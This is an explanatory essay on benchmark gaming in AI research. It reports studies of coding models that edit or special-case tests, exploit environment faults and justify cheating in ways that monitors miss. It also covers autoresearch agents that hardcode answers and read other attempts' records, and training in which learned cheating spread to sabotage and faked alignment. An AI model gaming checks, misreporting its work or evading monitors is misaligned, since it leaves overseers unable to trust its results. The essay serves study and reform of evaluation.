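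Special-casing is hard to measure with ordinary tests, because honest solutions pass them too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by making the tests contradict the task. In the vowel example, this could mean changing the expected answer for "cat" from 1 to 2, or keeping the original test and adding another that expects 2. A program that counts vowels correctly would then fail, so any program that passes has departed from the task description, and the pass rate measures cheating directly.

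They used a language model to alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the original programmer's fix failed the altered tests. They let the models see the tests and submit up to ten times. They instructed the models not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task description.

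When one expected answer in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote special cases for them, changed what counted as "equal", or wrote code that returned different outputs for the same input depending on how many times the test had called it.

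Whether all of this counts as cheating depends on the instructions. A human programmer whose tests contradict the written description might reasonably trust the tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Many of the passes under loose instructions could be fair guesses about what the user wanted. The models' behavior on SWE-bench is harder to excuse, because they had strict instructions to stop.

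Some models cheated much less when they could end a task by flagging it for a person. On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but not from writing code that special-cased them.

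Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate across all models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones. Repeated feedback therefore produced both more correct solutions and more cheating. Similarly, frequent testing helped speech researchers improve their systems but also gave them more chances to fit the test.

Other AI models don't reliably catch the cheating. Claude models used as monitors detected 86–89% of it on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, the cheating model had justified its code as "backward compatibility", which sounded plausible but contradicted the task.

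All the models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025 or earlier. Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, has since compared models' scores on coding benchmarks under an ordinary harness and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter harness. Cursor concluded that reward hacking is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, though GPT models generally showed smaller gaps. Cursor has its own model to sell, but it reported that this model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

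### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks that take a skilled person one hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take 16. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, even if it finishes the four-hour tasks in ten minutes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

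In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

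| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The usual rule may underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. It could also overestimate Sol, because if Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the missing attempts would mostly have been failures.

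METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

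METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of *detected* cheating is itself a proxy for actual cheating. If a lab trained its models to lower that rate, they might cheat less or just hide it better, and the lab could not tell which from the rate alone.

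### Does learning to cheat lead to other misconduct?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to coding tests. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share the aims of their training.

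The Anthropic team then repeated the training with an instruction saying that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but they did not develop the wider misconduct. A locksmith who picks a lock at her employer's request learns how to open locks but has no reason to conclude that she is a burglar. Similarly, a model has been trained on a lot of text that associates cheating with other bad behaviour, but learning to cheat may not strengthen that association if the instructions allow the cheating.

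Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, based on *ImpossibleBench*, and hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then put the models in simulated situations, including ones where a model could frame a colleague for an offence or blackmail someone to avoid being monitored. Models that had learned to cheat without permission misbehaved more than models that had never learned to cheat, while those that had learned with permission misbehaved about as much as those that never learned. But Jose and Stastny cite a replication by other researchers that found no measurable benefit from permission, so the effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

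They mainly wanted to test whether a model could learn the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. Afterwards it spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of the four document-trained runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

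A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how training on cheating will change it, although the document experiment used only one model. Surveys of researchers have a similar weakness, but perhaps for different reasons.

Permission to cheat during training can also make a model cheat less afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on solutions that all special-cased a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model special-cased less once the request was removed. It also passed more of the tests, including two it had never seen. With two of the four requests they tried, it did better than before training. The method can be fragile. In a related experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in the prompt made it much less effective.

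### How alike are the two failures?

A model that learns to special-case and a researcher who tunes to a test set go through similar steps:

| Step | Model in training | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy replaces the aim | Passing tests stands in for correct code | A benchmark score stands in for a better method |
| Feedback repeats | Each attempt earns a reward or doesn't | Each change raises or lowers the score |
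| Whatever scores well survives | Training makes rewarded answers more likely | She keeps changes that raise the score |
| New cases expose the difference | The vowel function fails on "banana" | Her method may lose part of its lead |

Selection favours whatever scores well, including lucky results and shortcuts, whether or not anyone intends it. Models can even exploit luck in the same way researchers do. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes notes the model wrote while repeating a measurement in the hope of a better result: "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". A researcher does the same thing when she reruns her experiment with different random settings and reports the best run.

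The two cases differ most in performance on new examples. The vowel function is useless outside its tests, whereas the better ImageNet models kept their lead on new pictures even though researchers had reused one test for years. The difference probably comes from how much the feedback reveals. Researchers can learn from a score whether a change helped, but not what the right answers are. A model that can read the tests can copy the answers. Consistent with this, cheating almost disappeared when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests.

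The main limit of the comparison is that the researcher had a fuller aim for the score to displace, while it is disputed whether a model ever had one. She wanted to understand language before she wanted a record, and Nguyen's definition of value capture requires rich or developing values like that. Someone who thinks models do have fuller aims could point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried to solve the whole problem first, and that permission to cheat should make little difference to a model that only ever wanted a passing score. A sceptic would reply that both patterns could come from human text, in which programmers try the honest way first and cheats tend to be bad in other ways too. A model's written reasoning can't settle this, because it often leaves out what influenced the answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, prompts included grading code that gave away an answer. When Claude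 3.7 Sonnet switched to that answer, its reasoning virtually never mentioned the code. If the sceptic is right, the model loses nothing it valued by special-casing, and any value capture happened to the people who chose its rewards.

### When an agent climbs the score

Coding agents can now do the researcher's job of raising a score. In autoresearch, a practice that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised, an agent gets a dataset, a scoring program and a file it may edit. It changes the file, runs the scoring program, keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. It can repeat this hundreds of times with nobody watching.

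In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) tried this on an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The agents had to write a program that takes a rough transcript of someone reciting, identifies the verses and splits the transcript between them. The program also had to recognise recordings that were not recitation. The score added up the errors on these three jobs, so lower was better, and a blank program scored 2.0.

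Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts with the same instructions and 258 recordings. Each attempt was limited to one hour or 30 experiments, and all six produced the same basic algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with an average score of 0.078 (lower is better). Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and averaged 0.007, about ten times better.

Most of that lead came late, and much of it from memorised answers. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned its answer, as the vowel function does for "piano". The scoring program printed the correct verses whenever an agent got a recording wrong, which made this easy, and the instructions didn't forbid using them.

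The team then changed the set-up. They gave the agents 151 recordings, kept 107 for a final test and told the agents so. The scoring program no longer printed correct answers, and each attempt ran in isolation. The average scores were:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, on the recordings the agents worked with | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Verse errors only, on the hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.085 |
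| All errors, on the hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |

Even after Codex stopped memorising answers, its scores on the recordings it worked with greatly overstated how well its programs would do on new ones. But it also identified and split verses better than Claude on the hidden recordings, which the researchers had not expected. Its overall score was worse because of a single mistake, when one of its programs failed to reject a recording that was not recitation. Only two of the hidden recordings were of this kind, so the mistake added 0.5 to its score. The long effort to lower the score was mostly wasted, but it did not make the program worse.

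The experiment can't show which change stopped the memorising, because the team made all the changes at once. With only three attempts per agent on one task, it also can't show that Codex is generally more inclined to cheat. Askarbekuly and colleagues say so, and cite earlier research in which both agents wrote special cases to pass tests.

The agents also found information that nobody had meant to give them. In one attempt, Codex read the records of earlier attempts and another agent's unfinished program. Claude twice saved notes for future attempts. The team discarded the Codex attempt and started each later attempt with a fresh copy of the files with no history.

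The app now uses the best program, which scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.760 for the one the team had built by hand over several months. This isn't a fair comparison between people and agents, because nobody had designed the older program for this score, and the team used the hidden recordings to choose the best program. But the result does show that a loop that encourages memorising can produce something useful with better safeguards.

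A less detailed report describes a similar mixture in AI safety research. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, says that Claude agents far outperformed human researchers on one task and also found ways to hack the measure of success.

In autoresearch, an agent raises the score and a person decides what the score is for, whereas a researcher used to do both. This might protect the person from value capture, since she no longer spends her days watching a number improve. But if she starts a loop in the evening and sees only the result in the morning, she may miss mistakes that she would have noticed had she made every change herself. Askarbekuly and colleagues discovered the memorised answers because they read the code. The agents did catch one problem. Both refused to fit a recording because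 they judged its label to be wrong, and a person who checked it confirmed the error.

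## Which reforms have been tried, and do they loosen the hold of scores?

Many benchmark reforms make a score harder to game, but people go on judging methods and models by it. Similarly, when the Quran app's developers stopped their coding agents from memorising answers, the agents still worked only to lower the score. Other reforms give scores less influence over which papers a conference publishes, which projects a funder supports or which models a lab releases.

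Only reforms that reduce a score's authority address value capture directly. By Nguyen's standard, people should keep checking a metric against their fuller values and be ready to revise or drop it. Making a test harder to cheat on doesn't make anyone do that. Chloe, the invented researcher who wants to understand language but judges her year by her score, would still do so if the test were cheat-proof. She might check the score against her values even less often, because she would have better reason to trust it, though her capture would also do less harm.

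### Making a score harder to game

The evidence is strongest for hidden tests. Cheating almost disappeared when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from coding models. On Kaggle, where prizes depend on scores on hidden data, contestants overfitted very little, though nobody ran the same contests without hidden data for comparison. Submission limits are easier to evade, and Baidu got around one by using 30 accounts. These measures, like Arena's label for preliminary scores, help keep contests fair, but they don't lead anyone to question whether a contest is worth winning.

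Margins of error do slightly more, because they can tell people to ignore a small lead. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks. On a test of that size, luck in the choice of tasks typically shifts a score of 44% by up to 4.3 points:

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 132) = 0.043

Artificial Analysis (2026) runs every task three times and reports Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 46% and three models tied for second with 42%. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of luck in how a model handles each one, but not in which tasks the designers chose. If a conference allowed bold type only for leads larger than luck would explain, many tables would have no clear winner. The researcher who judges her month by the bold number would then need another way to judge it.

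Few benchmark designers report such margins. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, covers 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, each examined by members of a group of 29 experts. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Many were presented as measures of something like reasoning or safety but lacked a definition of it that other researchers would accept.

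Bean and colleagues wrote a checklist for construct validity, in which they ask designers to define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, prepare for contamination and examine the mistakes models make. Designers who follow it have to compare the test with what they wanted to know, which a captured person no longer does. Their review covers benchmarks built before the checklist existed, so it can't show whether the checklist works. A designer can also fill in the checklist just once, while Nguyen's standard requires the people who use a test to keep checking it for as long as they use it.

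### A ranking built mostly on private tests

Artificial Analysis has made its Intelligence Index harder to game by keeping more of it secret. In September 2026, it doubled the weight of private tests to 40%, partly, it said, to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, released on 27 October, raised that weight to 60%, a figure that includes tests with public questions but secret answers.

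The new version is also meant to measure programming more realistically. FrontierCode 2.0, which carries 15% of the weight, is designed to test whether a program's maintainers would accept a model's change, not only whether the changed program runs. But according to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, automated tests and an AI judge grade the changes, so the score is still a proxy for what maintainers would decide.

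Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse on the new version. The best of them fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, says developers had raised their scores by optimising for public questions, and that keeping the new questions private removed this advantage.

The scores only partly support this explanation. If secrecy were the main cause, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, should have lost most of its ground on private tests. (Its developer had not yet released it for download.) These four tests account for nearly all of its 12-point gap with Claude Opus 5.5:

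| Test | Weight | Private? | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (physics) | 10% | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |

The two public tests contribute almost 7 of the 12 points. Kimi comes first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that was already in the index, as we would expect if its developers had practised for it. Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index, so developers may have had little time to prepare for it. But HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which labs have had much longer to study, and Kimi trails there by 31 points. The new mix of tasks probably explains more of the wider gap than gaming does.

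Artificial Analysis now has a better way to detect gaming. With version 5, it published a sample of questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and adjusted the sample so that models would score about the same on the public and private questions. A later model that scores much higher on the public questions was probably trained on them.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in every widely used test it examined, from 2% of the mathematics questions in MMLU to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Anyone can repeat that review because the questions are public. Private tests contain mistakes too. For version 5, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or wrong questions in AA-Omniscience, most of which outsiders could not have checked.

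Readers therefore have to trust the company, which has commercial ties to the labs it ranks. In a report on the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions for AI labs and other businesses, starting at $3,000 a quarter. Cognition, which supplies FrontierCode, also appeared as a satisfied customer on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Claude beat Astra on FrontierCode, so there is no sign of favouritism. An independent body could reduce the need for trust by inspecting the private questions without revealing them to the labs.

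Artificial Analysis revises its own index. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. In September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, because models had saturated it. It had delayed changes until then to keep the index stable during major launches, since people can't compare scores if the test keeps changing.

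In November, PYMNTS described the index as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. The labs don't have to ask whether it still measures what they care about. A lab that had adopted its place on the index as its goal could have pursued whatever each version contained.

### Changing what reviewers reward

In 2021, the main NLP conferences adopted a guideline against "not SOTA" reviews, which directly limits the weight reviewers can give to scores. Authors still complain about such reviews, but without a comparable count from before the change, we can't tell whether the reviews have become rarer.

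Reviewers who follow the rule need another way to judge a paper. *Position*, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez's 2026 argument for judging work by its ideas, suggests one. Authors would state an idea about how models work, predict a visible pattern that should appear if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for that pattern.

One of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples is mixup, a method that trains an image classifier on blends of two pictures, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, with labels in the same proportions. This training is meant to make the model behave more smoothly between examples, so its outputs should change in roughly a straight line as one picture gradually turns into the other. A reviewer can check this regardless of the classifier's ImageNet score. Diaz-Rodriguez uses mixup to show that good work already follows this pattern, so the example doesn't test what would happen if conferences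 required it.

Authors could also cheat under this system by looking for a pattern after the experiment and presenting it as a prediction. Registering the plan before the experiment would prevent that, and a workshop at the NeurIPS conference has tried it. But *Position*, the 2024 paper by Florian Karl and colleagues on unsuccessful experiments, says the practice has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves fast and researchers want the freedom to change their plans.

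*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, gives scores less authority by asking reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper showing that a new treatment of pronouns does not help could meet both criteria. By Nguyen's standard this is one of the better reforms, because a score is evidence for a particular claim and reviewers can ignore it when the claim is about something else.

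We don't know whether TMLR has changed what researchers work on. *Position*, the 2026 paper by Sobhan Lotfi and colleagues on ideas that need time, mentions it as a partial model but gives no evidence of its effects. Somebody could compare how often papers in TMLR and at the big conferences claim a new record, but even a large difference might only mean that researchers send their record-setting methods to the conferences.

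Venues for negative results have had mixed success. Karl and colleagues list an online journal that had been fairly inactive in recent years, a workshop on negative results in NLP, and a NeurIPS workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", which was still running in 2023. They also cite an economic model in which publishing negative results benefits both society and the competing researchers when competition is not too fierce, but not in a winner-takes-all race. A race for a benchmark record is close to winner-takes-all, and a team that publishes its failures saves its rivals the trouble of repeating them. A new workshop gives researchers somewhere to publish failures but doesn't remove this reason to withhold them.

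A reform at NeurIPS had a clearer effect, though on a different problem. Vanschoren recalls in *Benchmarking (in) AI research* that researchers had little incentive to create good datasets. Of 1,903 accepted papers, only four introduced new datasets and ten introduced benchmarks. In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for such work, with its own reviewing rules, and accepted 174 of almost 500 submissions. Many submissions analysed existing datasets and benchmarks, so the track rewards people for checking whether a measure is still worth using.

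It also rewards them for producing more benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 60 language-model benchmarks which found that saturation is now normal, and they complain that researchers respond by building new tests rather than questioning how the field evaluates models. Having more tests makes it easier to replace a bad one, but a captured researcher can still move from one leaderboard to the next without asking why she wants to lead it.

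### Several measures instead of one

HELM, a project that Stanford researchers launched in 2022, uses seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, robustness, fairness, efficiency and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. By the researchers' count, developers had previously tested models on an average of 17.9% of HELM's main scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. This made comparisons much fairer, but it doesn't show whether anyone chose a model or a project differently as a result. HELM's website also ranked models by the share of comparisons they won, so people could still compare models by a single number.

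Vanschoren describes another approach, called ADeLe, in which an AI judge rates each question in existing benchmarks from 0 to 5 on how much it requires various abilities. Combining these ratings with a model's answers gives a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Newer models generally score higher than older ones in these profiles, but not on every ability. A lab that looked at such a profile would at least have to decide which abilities it cared about.

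Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of each model next to its place on the index, and even this one extra number can change a decision. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points at $10.04 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. A customer who sees both figures has to decide whether three more points are worth paying about eight times as much.

Extra measures also give advertisers more to choose from, as OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra showed. Having several measures loosens the hold of any single score only if the reader already has a purpose to weigh them against.

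### Closing a leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, closed its popular Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, after evaluating more than 13,000 models in about two years. The maintainers said that the leaderboard was becoming obsolete and might encourage people to pursue irrelevant improvements. Nguyen's standard requires the people who run a metric to give it up for such reasons. OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified is a similar case. But the developers who had competed on Hugging Face's leaderboard could turn to many other rankings.

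Papers With Code, the public catalogue of papers, datasets and record scores, closed in July 2025. Its owner, Meta, gave little public explanation and redirected visitors to GitHub, so the closure is weak evidence of a change in attitude towards leaderboards. It could still help researchers find out who was captured, by letting them compare tasks that had popular rankings on the site with tasks that did not. If work on the ranked tasks fell faster after July 2025, some people had probably been pursuing the visibility the site offered. A captured researcher would have kept going, but so would anyone whose reviewers still expected a record score.

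The catalogue had also been useful for dropping bad tests. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the catalogue's page for Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures that its creators had withdrawn because it contained offensive content. The page carried a notice not to use the dataset. When the site closed, researchers lost one of the places where they might have seen such a warning.

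Publishing a corrected dataset may not stop researchers from using the faulty one. Longjohn and colleagues describe a dataset from a German bank that researchers use to practise predicting whether customers will repay loans. The documentation in one repository mixed up the meanings of eight variables. For example, it listed customers who owned their homes as living rent-free, and those who rented as owners. A statistician traced the correct meanings and donated a repaired version in 2019, but the faulty 1994 version is still widely used. Researchers have a reason to keep using a test they know is wrong, because a new method's score on it is easier to compare with scores in earlier papers.

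### Proposals for more than one way to succeed

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but stop them from deciding everything. They point out that reviewers already rate papers on several criteria, and that conferences then collapse these into one ranking. Instead, a conference could run several rankings in parallel and accept the best papers from each. These invented ratings, out of ten, show what would change for a conference with room for two papers:

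| Paper | Benchmark results | Originality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **9** | 3 | 6.0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | **7.0** |
| C | 6 | 7 | **6.5** |
| D | 2 | **9** | 5.5 |

A conference that ranks papers by their average would accept B and C. One that gives a place to the best paper on each criterion would accept A and D. This lets in D, a new approach that doesn't work well yet, but B loses its place despite being good on both criteria. A conference could avoid this by keeping most of its places for good all-round papers and reserving some for those that are best on a single criterion. It would still have to decide how many to reserve, as the proposal doesn't include a number.

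They also suggest drawing lots among papers of nearly equal quality, as some research funders already do. Many reviewers who are short of time rely on the same easy signal, such as a table of scores. Adding more reviewers doesn't correct that bias, because they share it, but a lottery reduces its effect. A lottery also makes small gains less valuable, since another two points on a benchmark won't improve the chances of a paper that is already good enough to enter the draw. Ben, the invented researcher who only wants the publication, would have little reason to spend a month on those two points. Chloe might still spend the month, because she would still use the score to judge whether her year went well.

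The proposals for protected venues and long-term funding are much vaguer. Lotfi and colleagues say that protected work should have limited time to develop and that somebody should track the results afterwards, but they don't say how much time or how to judge the results. Their own example shows why these details matter. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, in 1997. It later powered widely used voice assistants, but in 2003 it still looked unimportant by the field's usual measures. A five-year grant that began with the paper would have ended before then, and evaluators at that point might have judged the work a failure.

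The paper reports no trial of its proposals. It offers indirect evidence, including a study of 65 million papers and patents which found that small teams more often take research in new directions, while large teams more often develop existing work. It also cites a mathematical model in which scientists who share less information take longer to agree but are more likely to reach the right answer. Both findings support keeping some variety in a field, but neither shows that a conference with two rankings would produce more of it.

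Lotfi and colleagues think variety matters most in research on making AI safe, understandable and consistent with human values. People can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they may not agree on what makes a system safe or fair, and some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. If the field adopts one measure of safety too early, such as how often a model refuses requests, labs may spend years improving it before anyone has shown that it tracks safety.

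One reply is that safety research needs more measurement, because a developer who can't measure a danger can't show that a model avoids it. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the field should develop such measures, but they object to using a measure to judge success before anyone has checked it against the aim. This is close to Nguyen's standard, and it would also apply to any measure they might propose.

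### What would decide instead?

If researchers relied less on scores, they would have to rely more on other ways of judging work, which might be worse. Before benchmarks, people relied on reputation, and few would have listened to the unknown Simon Funk without the Netflix leaderboard. A reviewer rating originality has no comparable score to check their judgment against, and may rate a paper as more original if it comes from a famous laboratory. Anonymous reviewing reduces this risk, but reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper, especially if the experiments needed a lot of computing power.

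Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that the field needs no reform because rich companies already give some researchers the freedom to ignore benchmarks. They reply that these companies would then choose which questions anyone explores. This is a good argument for public funding of slow research, but a public funder needs some way to tell whether its money is well spent, which is partly why DARPA adopted scores.

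Lotfi and colleagues claim that if they are wrong, their proposals will cause only "some inefficiency". That is too optimistic if the reforms let well-known people publish weak ideas or protect methods that would have failed a fair test. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that some protected work will fail and that nobody can tell in advance which ideas deserve protection. Time limits would keep these losses down if somebody is willing to enforce them.

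A replacement for benchmark scores could also become a goal in itself. If conferences gave every paper a public rating for originality, authors would learn which kinds of paper were rated highly, and some would start to judge their work by that rating. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML introduced Gold and Silver awards for reviewers, based on the quality of their reviews. Lotfi and colleagues welcome the awards and want the best reviews to count as scholarly publications. Both ideas might well improve reviewing, but they would also give researchers another simple mark of success to pursue.

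No choice of metric can rule this out, so it matters how easily people can change the metric later. A conference can rewrite its reviewing form every year. Lotfi and colleagues warn that governments are beginning to write benchmarks into AI regulation, where they will be much harder to revise. A legislature could reduce that risk by putting only the aim into law, such as limiting a model's usefulness to hackers, and leaving the choice of test to guidance. That guidance would expire after two years unless somebody could show that the test still serves the aim.
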